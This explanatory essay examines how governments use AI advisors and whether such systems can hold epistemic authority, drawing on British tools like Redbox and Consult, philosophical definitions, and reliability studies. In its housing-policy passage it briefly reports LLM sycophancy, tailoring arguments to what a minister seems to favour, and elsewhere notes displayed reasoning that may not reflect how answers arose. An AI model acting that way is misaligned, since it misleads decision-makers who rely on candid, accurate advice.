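# The epistemic authority of AI advisors in public policymaking

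## How governments take advice and where AI now enters

An AI advisor is an AI system whose output informs a public decision that a person or body formally takes. Ministers, legislators and officials began to consult such systems in large numbers after chatbots came into general use in late 2022. They now use them to condense evidence, estimate the effects of a measure, compare options and write text. Governments have always relied on people who know more than they do, so they have long faced the questions of how far to believe a better-informed source and who is responsible for the result when the source is wrong. The new source is often a commercial product, which holds no office and which thousands of officials may consult on the same day.

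### Who advises whom, and with what

In the executive, most advice comes from permanent officials. Under the Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854, in effect the founding document of the British civil service, their task was to "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, opens with that phrase. Officials advise mainly through the submission, a short document that sets out a problem, the options and a recommended course. A junior official usually drafts it, senior officials question and amend it, and the minister accepts it, changes it or sends it back. Ministers also appoint their own political advisers, who look at the same proposals with the party and the voters in mind.

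Governments convene expert committees of scientists, doctors or economists for questions beyond their officials' competence. They also hire consultants for work they lack the staff to do. A typical example is analysing the replies to public consultations, in which anyone may comment on a proposal. British departments usually outsource this analysis, which can take months, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service*.

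Legislators have far fewer people to call on. Research services such as the House of Commons Library in London and the Congressional Research Service in Washington write neutral briefings for members of every party. Committee staff, party researchers and lobbyists provide much of their other advice. Members can also get information from the executive by submitting written questions, which officials answer in the minister's name.

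Practice is often rougher than this. Laura Gilbert, who directed the British government's Incubator for AI, recalls in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) that more than once four men from the same school made a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. Gilbert is arguing for AI in policymaking and has reason to show the older methods at their worst. Still, a comparison between AI advice and those methods should include such cases, because AI sometimes displaces hurried work by a few people rather than months of careful work by a department.

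What all these people supply comes down to four products:

- An **evidence summary** condenses what studies, statistics and past experience show about a problem.
- A **forecast** estimates what will happen, for instance how many people will claim a new benefit or how much a tax will raise.
- An **option appraisal** compares courses of action, usually including that of doing nothing, against criteria such as cost and fairness.
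- **Draft text** is anything from a briefing note or a parliamentary answer to the clauses of a bill.

Readers can check a summary against its sources within hours, but they may have to wait years to check a forecast against events. An appraisal never rests on facts alone, because someone has to decide how much fairness matters relative to cost. Draft text often includes the other three, though it seems the most modest of the four. Whoever writes the first version of a submission chooses which evidence appears and which options the minister sees.

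Governments used machine learning for forecasting before chatbots existed. *The potentials and limitations of using artificial intelligence for policymaking* (2025), a chapter in the *Handbook of Policy Advice*, describes AI systems that monitor developments, predict risks and estimate the likely effects of policies. Most recent cases involve the other three products and a different technology.

### How the systems work

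That technology is the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the developer's software adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Further training then makes answers that people or automatic checks rate highly more likely. When a user types a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not include looking up facts. A plain chatbot works only from the patterns in its numbers and what the user typed, which is why it can produce a convincing reference to a report that does not exist. In a retrieval system, software first searches a chosen set of documents for relevant passages and inserts them into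 the request, so that the answer can draw on them and cite them. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* describes this design in an early British government tool, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes it in a chatbot for the public. An agent runs the model in a loop with tools. The model proposes a step, such as a web search, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. The Institute for Government's example is an agent that searches for good information on benefits reform and compiles it into the first draft of a submission. In early 2025 the Institute still described such agents as a future development, but they are now ordinary commercial products.

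### Government tools, built and bought

Britain has the best-documented use of AI in policy advice. The Incubator for AI, a technical team inside government, built a set of tools that ministers launched in January 2025 under the name Humphrey. Three of them related directly to policy advice. Redbox let civil servants upload documents and ask for a summary, a redraft or a translation, according to *Redbox*, the official transparency record from the science and technology department (DSIT). Parlex searched decades of parliamentary debate to help officials plan a bill's passage. Consult sorts replies to public consultations by theme.

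Redbox had more than 1,000 users across two departments in early 2025, according to the Institute for Government. By that summer it had over 6,000, who sent some 30,000 messages a week, as the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch reports in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* In October the incubator announced that it was ending Redbox. Microsoft had made Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant, free to many departments, so there was much less need for a separate government product. In May 2026 the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the department had closed both Redbox and Parlex, and that "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken several of its pilots (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026).

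Commercial products took over on a much larger scale. The tax authority, HMRC, began with 32,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and planned for 50,000 in 2026, according to *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025). AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice had agreed to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. Redbox had also relied on commercial models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the government controlled the software around them. By switching, it gave up that control and, with it, some say over what instructions the model receives and how its sources appear on the screen.

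The trade ministry kept its own version of Redbox, which it had adapted over two years and now runs as DBT Assist. The tool includes a Submissions Checker, which criticises a draft's argument and evidence before the draft goes to a minister. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, quote a policy adviser who found it "an independent pair of eyes". This is one user's opinion, published on the developers' own blog, and is weak evidence that ministers get better submissions.

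Consult survived the closures, and the evidence for it is stronger. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covered a consultation on the reform of disability and health benefits, for which 125 reviewers went through 87,738 responses to its questions. Consult's choice of themes agreed more closely with the reviewers' choices than the reviewers agreed with one another. Reviewers left the suggested themes unchanged for 73% of responses and took about 19 seconds over each, according to the summary on the incubator's page *Insights*. The 73% reflects reviewers' acceptance of suggestions as well as Consult's accuracy, because someone who starts from a suggestion may keep it unless they see a reason to change it. An earlier trial with the Scottish Government is a better test of accuracy. Experts also reviewed more than 2,000 responses by hand, and the overall ranking of themes hardly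 changed. In a smaller exercise with 800 responses, staff found the themes sooner but still had to read every response to write the full report. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* has an annex on the use of Consult, so the tool has moved from trials to actual policymaking.

Singapore also built its own AI tools. Pair Chat helps officials with emails, research and ideas, and a companion tool, Ideathon, combines several models and lets users adjust how creative the answers are. In early 2025, the Institute for Government cited both as signs that other governments were already using AI to generate policy ideas.

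### Ministers and their chatbots

Some office-holders consult AI directly instead of going through their officials. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on the "active pension", a measure to encourage people to work past retirement age, and was astonished by what it offered, including specific wording. He did not name the tool, and nothing public shows whether any of that wording reached the bill. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot, mostly Anthropic's Claude. He gives it loose thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked about this, his ministry denied that he had used chatbots in his capacity as minister. AlgorithmWatch is surely right that it is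 hard to see how a minister's thinking about his own field could fall outside his office.

When ministers use AI directly, it changes the position of officials, whose influence depends partly on what reaches the minister and when. The Institute for Government says this could help, because better-informed ministers can challenge advice more sharply, but warns that ministers may also pick up superficial talking points and become attached to them.

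AI may also have influenced the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, but this case is much less certain. Observers traced the rates to a simple formula, and several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch says the connection cannot be proved, and an economist working quickly could have reached the same formula without AI.

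### Drafting laws and answering parliaments

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, with a plan to use AI to draft new laws, track the effects of existing ones through court rulings and public services, and propose amendments. At the launch, the government set a target of cutting the time lawmaking takes by up to 70%.

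Ireland, by contrast, started by discouraging the use of AI. In June 2023 its National Cyber Security Centre recommended that public bodies not use generative AI to answer parliamentary questions or to help design or draft government policy, according to a minister's written answer in the record of the Oireachtas (2025), the Irish parliament. The position on policy work has since softened. In May 2025 one department encouraged its staff to use AI more, and its minister mentioned research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", as reported in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence to be used in drafting Government department documents* (2025). Guidelines for the whole public service accept AI-written drafts of reports, according to The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports*.

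Departments confirmed in August 2026 that civil servants may use certain AI tools but still may not use them to write replies to members of parliament, Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. Members may use AI to write their questions without such a restriction. They asked more than 41,000 questions in roughly the first five months of 2026, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025, according to Burne (2026) in *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked*. These counts don't establish that AI caused the increase. Pressure on the ban will probably grow, because in November a paper for a cabinet committee urged ministers to treat AI as a reason to rethink how government operates, according to the headline of The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*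 (2026).

Rules of this kind depend on distinguishing between drafting policy and helping with the paperwork around it, which is hard to do. Northern Ireland's agriculture department told the assembly member Patsy McGlone that it had not used AI to "directly draft" legislation or policy in the previous year. In the same answer, which McGlone (2026) published as *AQW 44969/22-27*, it said it had used AI to summarise reports, help develop documents and carry out the first analysis of consultation data. The First Minister's department, in McGlone's *AQW 44967/22-27* (2026), reported using AI to draft and refine briefing materials. These uses produce evidence summaries and draft text, which count as advice under the account given above, and a minister may well base a decision on them.

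### Supplying, recommending, deciding

An AI system can play three roles in a public decision. It **supplies material** when it finds, sorts or condenses information for a person to reason from, as Consult does with replies and Parlex did with old debates. It **recommends** when its output proposes or favours a course of action, as when a chatbot suggests a policy or the wording of a bill. It **decides** when its output takes effect without any person or body adopting it, as the title of Albania's AI "minister" for public procurement suggests.

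An AI tool can move from supplying information to recommending policy without anyone noticing. At a civil service festival in 2024, the Redbox team used the tool to analyse a paper on the problems of Britain's electricity grid and then summarise a regulator's ideas for improving it. A summary of proposed remedies is close to a list of options, and the minister may never see an idea that it leaves out. The Institute for Government warns of a similar risk when LLMs write first drafts. A draft may implicitly rank some political principles above others, and an official who fails to notice will pass the ranking on as advice.

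The distinction between recommending and deciding is formal, since a named person or body must still adopt a recommendation, however briefly they look at it. Most government uses of AI now stop short of deciding. Filgueiras (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, likewise argues that the important change is in how governments construct knowledge, rather than a transfer of policy to machines. How far to believe an advisor matters to someone who still has a decision to make, so the question applies to AI that supplies material and AI that recommends.

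## What epistemic authority is and whether an AI system can have it

An epistemic authority is a source that knows much more than you about some domain, or is much better placed to know, and whose word therefore deserves special weight in what you believe about it. A doctor usually has this standing for a patient, and a pensions actuary has it for a minister who is new to pensions. Philosophers defined the term with people in mind. Whether an AI advisor can qualify depends on whether an authority must have beliefs, give reasons or be accountable for its claims.

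### Jäger's definition, clause by clause

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate for an Oxford handbook, starts from two simpler ideas. One makes a source an authority for you if you believe that it is much better placed than you are. This helps explain whom people follow, but it turns any charlatan with followers into an authority. The other requires that the source really be much better placed, whatever you believe, and so it counts an economist as an authority for a minister who has never heard of her. Jäger combines the two and adds a condition about help. A source is then an authority for a person, in a particular domain, at a particular time and for a particular epistemic goal, if:

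1. it is in a substantially better position than the person to reach that goal;
2. this position makes it able to help the person get there;
3. it is prepared to give that help; and
4. the person believes all this, and is right.

Superiority is a matter of degree. If a source is right 80% of the time and you are right 78% of the time, Jäger would not normally call it your authority. He sets no minimum gap, because the right gap depends on the domain, the goal and the stakes. The gap can also be too wide. An econometrician may know exactly why a forecast of house prices failed but be unable to explain it to anyone without the same training, which is why the definition mentions the ability to help.

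A source's authority depends on the user's goal, because knowing something differs from understanding it. One source may give a minister the right figure for the cost of a housing subsidy, while another is better at explaining why the cost keeps rising. Authority also depends on time, because sources change. In Jäger's example, a doctor whose advice has always been sound suddenly tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, and the patient should stop treating her as an authority. An AI advisor can change as abruptly when its supplier replaces the underlying model.

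Jäger points out that authority does not automatically pass along a chain, which matters in government because advice there passes through many hands. Suppose that a chatbot is an authority for a junior official, who is an authority for the minister. If the minister does not know that the official used a chatbot, he is trusting the official and has no belief about the chatbot. The chatbot therefore does not satisfy the clause about belief and is not an authority for him, even if its sentences reach him unchanged.

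In *False Authorities*, Jäger (2024) calls a source a false authority when someone mistakenly believes it is an epistemic authority. He divides false authorities into quacks, who wrongly think they are competent, and charlatans, who believe or know that they are not. An overrated chatbot fits neither description if, as most philosophers assume, it has no beliefs about its own competence, but its users can still mistake it for an authority.

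### Expertise and the right to decide

Unlike epistemic authority, expertise does not depend on who is asking. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, requires an expert's true beliefs about a domain to reach an absolute threshold. Under his later definition, which Jäger quotes, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people, and a very substantial number of true ones. Knowing more than most people is not enough by itself. As *What do experts know* points out, anyone who has taken a college chemistry course probably knows more chemistry than most people, but few such students are chemistry experts.

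An authority need not reach any such threshold. Jäger cites the philosopher Michel Croce's example of a grandmother who can tell her grandchild how fish breathe, though she is not an ichthyologist. Conversely, an expert who cannot or will not help you is not your authority in Jäger's sense. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* stresses that you can also use experts without taking their word for anything. For example, an official who follows every step of a tax economist's calculation relies on her skill to produce it, but believes the result because of the arithmetic.

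Practical authority, the right to decide or command, concerns action. For the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a legitimate authority's directive gives people a reason to act that replaces their own reasons on the matter. When a finance minister caps a department's budget, officials there treat the cap as settled instead of weighing it against the merits of spending more. Raz held that such power is normally legitimate when following its directives helps people comply with the reasons that already apply to them better than judging for themselves would. Sometimes one person has both practical and epistemic authority. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who has command because she knows more about fires. But the right to decide may belong to a housing minister who knows little about housing rather than to an academic who knows a great deal about it.

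Linda Zagzebski's account, which has shaped much of the debate since 2012, extends Raz's idea from action to belief. Raz asks whether following an authority's directives would help you act better. Zagzebski holds that you should take a person as an epistemic authority when you conscientiously judge that believing what they believe is more likely to give you the truth than working it out yourself. In a second version, you judge whether believing them is more likely to give you a belief that will survive your own careful reflection. From these conditions she derives preemption, the view that the authority's judgment should replace your own reasons. Many philosophers reject preemption.

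The parallel is imperfect. You can obey a command that you think is wrong, but, as Benjamin McMyler observes, you cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting it for the truth. A command also creates a new reason to act, whereas a forecast is only evidence of what will happen anyway. Zagzebski's test depends on the judgment of the person taking advice, so a source could pass because a careful minister misjudged it. Jäger's definition would not count such a source as an authority. His definition suits AI advice better, because a chatbot's fluent writing can impress people whether or not it is accurate.

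### Must an authority have beliefs?

The most direct argument against AI authority is that LLMs lack mental states such as belief, which knowledge and understanding require. Being an authority in a domain means knowing or understanding much more about it than novices do, so on this argument LLMs cannot be authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, takes the argument from the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who discusses it but does not accept its conclusion.

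Hauswald sees three ways to respond: accept the conclusion, credit LLMs with beliefs, or change the definition. He chooses the third. On his account, deferring to an LLM means treating its outputs as sufficient evidence for believing certain propositions. The outputs qualify as such evidence if they are reliably related to the truth, regardless of what happens inside the LLM.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from Jäger's definition. Lange argues that some AI systems already serve as authorities in the way human experts do, and that some outperform experts in particular applications. They also detect patterns that no person could find, which puts users in the position of laypeople. Lange adds that human experts and AI systems both often reason in ways an outsider cannot follow, but this is no evidence of authority, since an unreliable forecaster can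 be just as hard to follow. To the argument that AI systems cannot be authorities because they lack beliefs, Lange replies that they seem so clearly to serve as authorities already that we should reject any account that says they cannot. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks the appearance is misleading. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that displays of step-by-step "reasoning" make chatbots seem like minds, and that users then rely on them beyond their demonstrated abilities.

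A better reply asks why an adviser's belief should matter to the person taking the advice. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from good sources. Her pupils seem to learn about evolution from her, though she doesn't believe what she tells them. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio uses AI to ask a related question, whether a source must have knowledge itself to produce it in others. The teacher's example suggests that it need not. But she relies on textbooks whose writers had the knowledge, and defenders of the belief requirement can say that an LLM at best passes on what people wrote. This objection has some force when an LLM summarizes published studies, but less when it makes a forecast that nobody had made before.

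Bell (2026) objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald's definition would make an authority of anything reliable, including the rings of a tree, which are excellent evidence of its age. Jäger's condition that an authority be "prepared" to help partly answers this objection, since tree rings, unlike a chatbot, cannot take a question and adjust to what the questioner needs to know. Anyone who takes "prepared" to mean willing in the way people are will say that a chatbot still fails the condition, but many AI systems meet it if the word means disposed to respond helpfully when asked.

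Some belief-based accounts also require an authority to be able to communicate reasons. Chatbots do produce reasons, but studies that Lack and colleagues cite show that the displayed steps may not match the process that led to the answer. This is less damaging for policy advice than it sounds, because an official can check whether an argument about rent control is sound without knowing what caused the chatbot to produce it. The mismatch matters when she cannot check the argument and takes the displayed steps as proof that the system worked carefully.

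### Indifference to truth and the lack of a responsible speaker

Mizrahi also argues that the outputs of LLMs do not deserve the respect due to an authority because LLMs are "bullshit machines", a term that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's analysis of speech made without regard for whether it is true. But a thermometer has no regard for truth either, and people can still rely on its readings if they are accurate. LLM outputs should also be judged by their accuracy, which requires evidence about particular kinds of question.

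Mizrahi's other argument is that an LLM cannot take responsibility for what it produces. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the widely held view that scientists depend on work they cannot check, so they must trust one another, not just find one another reliable, and can trust only people who can be held to account. On this view, if nobody fully understands what a neural network has learned, scientists have nobody to trust about it.

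Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* replies with the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2 without trusting it, provided that trustworthy researchers have run tests that firmly establish its reliability for the task. This seems right, and it preserves part of Koskinen's point, because responsible people are still needed to do the testing. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) likewise notes that AI systems have no reputation at stake when they make claims, though others can hold their developers to account. A statistician who misleads a minister may lose her career, which is part of the minister's reason for believing her. The minister lacks that reason to believe an AI advisor, so test results have to provide one instead.

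### Expert, instrument or something else

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that even a very accurate AI system lacks expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the knower. They argue that expertise requires a certain relation to understanding, as well as intellectual abilities that AI systems do not display. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they conclude that LLMs have at most "weak authority" in certain contexts. They think a person and an AI system that the person has learned to use well can together be both an expert and an authority.

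The conclusion about expertise doesn't settle the question of authority, since Jäger's grandmother has one without the other. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) makes this point in reply to Eloïse Boisseau, who attacks the comparison of AI with human experts. The paper says the comparison was meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. The proposal about combinations fits a housing analyst who knows when the software's estimates go wrong, but a minister who opens a chatbot because he knows nothing about housing has little to contribute to such a partnership.

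In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau suspects that describing AI systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses" leads people to give them the deference once reserved for human experts. Lack and colleagues similarly contrast these systems with calculators, maps and clocks, which people trust for their design and calibration without crediting them with judgment. Yet they allow that a generative AI tool can be a legitimate authority for a task if the user understands what it does. Their example is a researcher who asks for a summary of articles she has already chosen, knows that the tool will not find missing studies or verify the findings, and checks the summary against the originals. Few patients could meet a comparable condition for their doctors, but the stricter demand makes sense where a source has nothing like medical training and licensing to show that it is reliable.

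A source can also have features of both an instrument and an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, finds both in AI systems and argues that scientists' grounds for relying on these systems are new. Majszak and Sartori also think that the categories can overlap. Bell would leave the definitions alone and, to answer a particular question, treat an AI system as if it were a human adviser. For instance, a layperson choosing between two human experts looks at their track records, their interests and whether other experts agree. Bell argues that the same evidence helps with two AI systems, unless some difference between people and machines makes that evidence unreliable. Agreement may be unreliable because several chatbots that learned from much the same text can share an error.

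### A weather model, a budget office and a chatbot

Three sources of advice to government show what the definitions imply. The first is a computer model that a national weather service runs to predict rainfall. Its domain is narrow, covering only the state of the atmosphere over a region in the coming days. Within that domain, it is better placed than almost everyone, including an emergency planner who must decide whether to evacuate a valley. The decision also depends on roads, flood defences and whether residents will leave, which the model does not cover. The model also isn't prepared to help in any ordinary sense, since it only fills a grid with numbers. The forecasters who turn the numbers into a warning and answer the planner's call are prepared to help. The weather service is therefore the clearer authority on Jäger's definition, which fits his suggestion that the authority of instruments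 derives from that of people. Hauswald's definition would let the model itself qualify, but the planner has the same reason to believe the forecast under either definition.

Jäger allows groups to be authorities, so a budget office that forecasts the deficit can be one. Its domain is revenue, spending and borrowing under stated policies, which most legislators are far less able to estimate. Treasury economists with similar data and models may be nearly as good, so for them the office is more like a colleague whose figures they should compare with their own. The office publishes its reasoning and answers questions from committees, but there are limits to the help it can give. British law forbids the Office for Budget Responsibility to consider the effects of alternative policies, so it cannot cost an opposition party's plan even though it has the skill. On that question, it is not an authority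 for the party in Jäger's sense.

A chatbot's brief on housing policy is the hardest case because housing policy spans several domains. The brief may cover planning law, building costs, the effects of rent control and the state of one town's sewers, and the system may be good on some of these and poor on others. The brief may also recommend a policy, which involves deciding whose interests matter more. A person who is less well placed than the system to judge one of these points can be better placed to judge another.

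The chatbot is much more responsive than the other two, since it will rephrase a paragraph ten times and answer follow-up questions at midnight. But Jäger's condition concerns help with the person's *epistemic* goals. LLMs are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, so a minister who hints that he favours rent control may get a better argument for it while understanding the evidence less well. The help must also come from the source's superior position. A clear, confident brief may owe its clarity to the system's skill at writing, which doesn't show that the system is well placed to judge the effects of rent control.

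### One system, a new minister and a specialist

Suppose that the chatbot is accurate on the published research about rent control. It could be an authority on that research for a minister in her first week, since it is far better placed than she is and can explain the findings in terms she follows. It probably is not one for an official who has studied rents for fifteen years, because she may know of an unpublished evaluation or remember why an earlier scheme collapsed. The same official may know little planning law, and the chatbot could be an authority for her on that subject. As the minister learns, it may stop being an authority for her.

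The minister has the most to gain from the chatbot but is the least able to tell whether it deserves belief. Jäger's definition requires her belief about the source to be true, and she does not know enough about housing to judge whether it is. Thomas Grundmann, in work that Jäger discusses, lists signs she can check without that knowledge: whether other authorities disagree, whether the answer contradicts itself, and whether it implies something false in a field she does know. These checks catch some errors, but not a plausible, consistent mistake about rents that nobody else has examined yet.

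To be an authority for a minister, a source only has to be much better placed than she is, so several sources may qualify at once. Jäger reserves the term "ultimate authority" for a source with no superior in the domain. A chatbot that knows far more about rents than a new minister may still know less than the specialist who works for her, whom she can also ask.

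## Which policy questions AI can be shown to answer reliably

A new minister who knows too little about housing to judge a chatbot's claims about rent control faces what Goldman calls the novice/expert problem. If her housing specialist and the chatbot disagree, she needs a good reason to believe one of them while she is still a novice. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Signs of interest or bias bear mainly on whether a source is honest and the other four on whether it is competent, and a source can be one without the other.

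### Arguments, agreement and credentials

An expert's argument rests mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge. The novice may still learn something from how a debate between experts goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, polished replies are weak evidence of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. They are almost no evidence in the case of an LLM, which can produce a fluent reply to any objection in seconds and will argue the opposite case just as fluently for the next person who asks.

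Agreement looks more promising, because the minister can put her question to three chatbots in a minute. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this helps. Suppose that a source X asserts a claim H. How far this should move her depends on how much likelier X is to assert H when it is true than when it is false. When a second source Y agrees, she multiplies two such ratios:

P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false) × P(Y asserts H | X does, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X does, and H is false)

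A second chatbot's agreement adds no evidence if it is as likely to agree with the first chatbot's errors as with its correct answers. For example, suppose two chatbots each endorse 80% of the true claims put to them and 20% of the false ones. If a minister starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, one endorsement raises the probability that it is true to 80%. A second endorsement raises it to about 94% if the chatbots err independently, but leaves it at 80% if they make the same errors.

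Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, so agreement can add weight even without independence. The minister would still want to know how often different systems make the same errors, and they seem to do so often. *CogGym* (2026) compares AI models' answers with people's answers in published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from rival developers, tended to succeed and fail at matching people on the same experiments, with some notable exceptions. Goldman points out that human experts trained in the same field also share influences, but a minister can find an economist from a different school much more easily than a chatbot that learned from different text.

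Credentials show that established experts judged someone competent, but they have never been much of a guarantee that the person can predict the future. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going.

The nearest thing an AI system has to a credential is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. We can infer less from that score than from a person's exam result. Someone who passes an exam in advanced statistics can almost certainly count the bars in a chart, but we can't safely assume the same of a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants, and asked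 each question several times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

These rates would be too pessimistic for ordinary office work, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The gap between the two scores still matters to a department, because an official may test a tool once on a table of housing statistics, get a correct answer, and then rely on the tool for a year.

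### Track records, and what they need

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust a source. A novice can check some past claims even if she could not judge them when they were made, because a statement that only specialists can assess at one time may be open to everyone at another. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. A source that keeps getting such predictions right gives even a novice good reason to believe it.

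*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether novices can solve the problem by assessing experts in this way. A minister is better placed than Goldman's solitary novice because a government can pay people to track how often advisers are right. AI systems are also unusually easy to test, since an evaluator can put a thousand questions to a model in an afternoon, while a human adviser may take a career to answer that many. But the record applies only to the version tested, and suppliers replace versions every few months.

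A track record also requires questions that eventually get an answer, and policy questions differ greatly in this respect:

| Question | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What do the studies say? | What has research found about rent control? | Reading the studies |
| What will happen? | Will rents in the city rise by more than 5% next year? | The official figure, when it appears |
| What would happen if we did X? | How much lower would rents be with a cap than without one? | An experiment or a careful comparison, since nobody sees both futures |
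| What ought to be done? | Should the government cap rents? | No observation by itself |

A minister who asks whether a rent cap "works" may be asking all four questions at once. A chatbot can answer them all in one paragraph and in the same confident tone, although the evidence for its reliability is quite different for each.

Once a computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof, a reader can believe it without trusting the system that found it. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples from 2026: AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Policy advice cannot be checked this way. If rents fall two years after a cap, the cause may be the cap, a recession or a thousand new flats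 that builders had already begun. Machine-checked mathematics shows that AI systems can reason extremely well, but not that they can predict what a rent cap would do.

### What the studies say

The best-known British trial of AI on evidence reviews is now dated, because it ran from January to March 2024 with tools such as ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025) asked two junior researchers to review how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK, one with AI tools and one without. The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the human one 117.75, a saving of 23%. Nearly all the gain came in analysing the papers, which took 15 hours instead of 34, and in synthesis, which took 18.5 instead of 32.5. The government departments that had commissioned the work thought the AI-assisted first draft weaker,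 and revisions offset some of the gain, taking 27 hours against 18.25.

Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews similar in quality, but the contents differed. One cited 20 studies and the other 22, and only four appeared in both. Each named six ways in which technology affects growth, and Egan and colleagues matched four of them by theme, but findings under the same theme could still differ. Under "cost barriers", the human review found that larger firms can better absorb the high costs of new technology, while the AI-assisted one found that technology can lower fixed costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. A minister deciding whether to subsidise small firms could draw different lessons from the two. Because there was only one researcher on each side, the study can't show how much of the difference came from the AI. Two people working without it might have differed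 as much, and Egan and colleagues say that their results do not generalise.

Another older experiment, reported in Safaei and Longo's *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, tested whether AI could write the briefing notes that ministers read. It compared notes written by AI alone, by people alone, and by AI with human editing. Two panels of retired senior public servants judged the notes, and only one panel knew that AI was involved. The AI tools of the time could not produce useful briefings on their own, but the panels' comments suggested that AI drafts might supplement an analyst's work.

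A later pilot involved more researchers, but measured opinion rather than accuracy. From October 2024 to April 2025, ten researchers used AI tools on 19 evidence products for the British Foreign Office, most of them reviews with six days of research time. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classed the researchers' comments as positive, negative or mixed. On speed, 44% were positive and 6% negative, while on output quality, 22% were positive and 28% negative. The researchers found the tools most helpful for getting to know a topic and least helpful for judging sources and writing. Such findings date quickly, as an example cited in the paper shows. In 2023, two researchers found that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT offered them did not exist, and advised against using it for research. Two years later they repeated the test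 with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended that tool.

Two more recent evaluations cover related tasks. DSIT reports that Consult achieved an F1 score of 0.76 for sorting consultation replies in its first live evaluation. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system applies wrong labels or misses right ones. *CIVI* (2026) tests AI agents that search the web for civic information. On the 150 questions that people also answered, the people got 92.67% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.33% and GPT-5.4 71.33%. People were clearly more reliable at looking up this information, but newer models have since replaced both, so the gap may be smaller now.

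An official can catch a misquoted study by opening it, but she cannot tell from a summary which studies it leaves out. The two summaries in the British trial both looked competent, yet they shared only four references. A department could test for omissions by having specialists list, in advance, the studies that any sound review of a topic must include. This would cost little, and a minister would learn more from it than from another comparison of hours spent.

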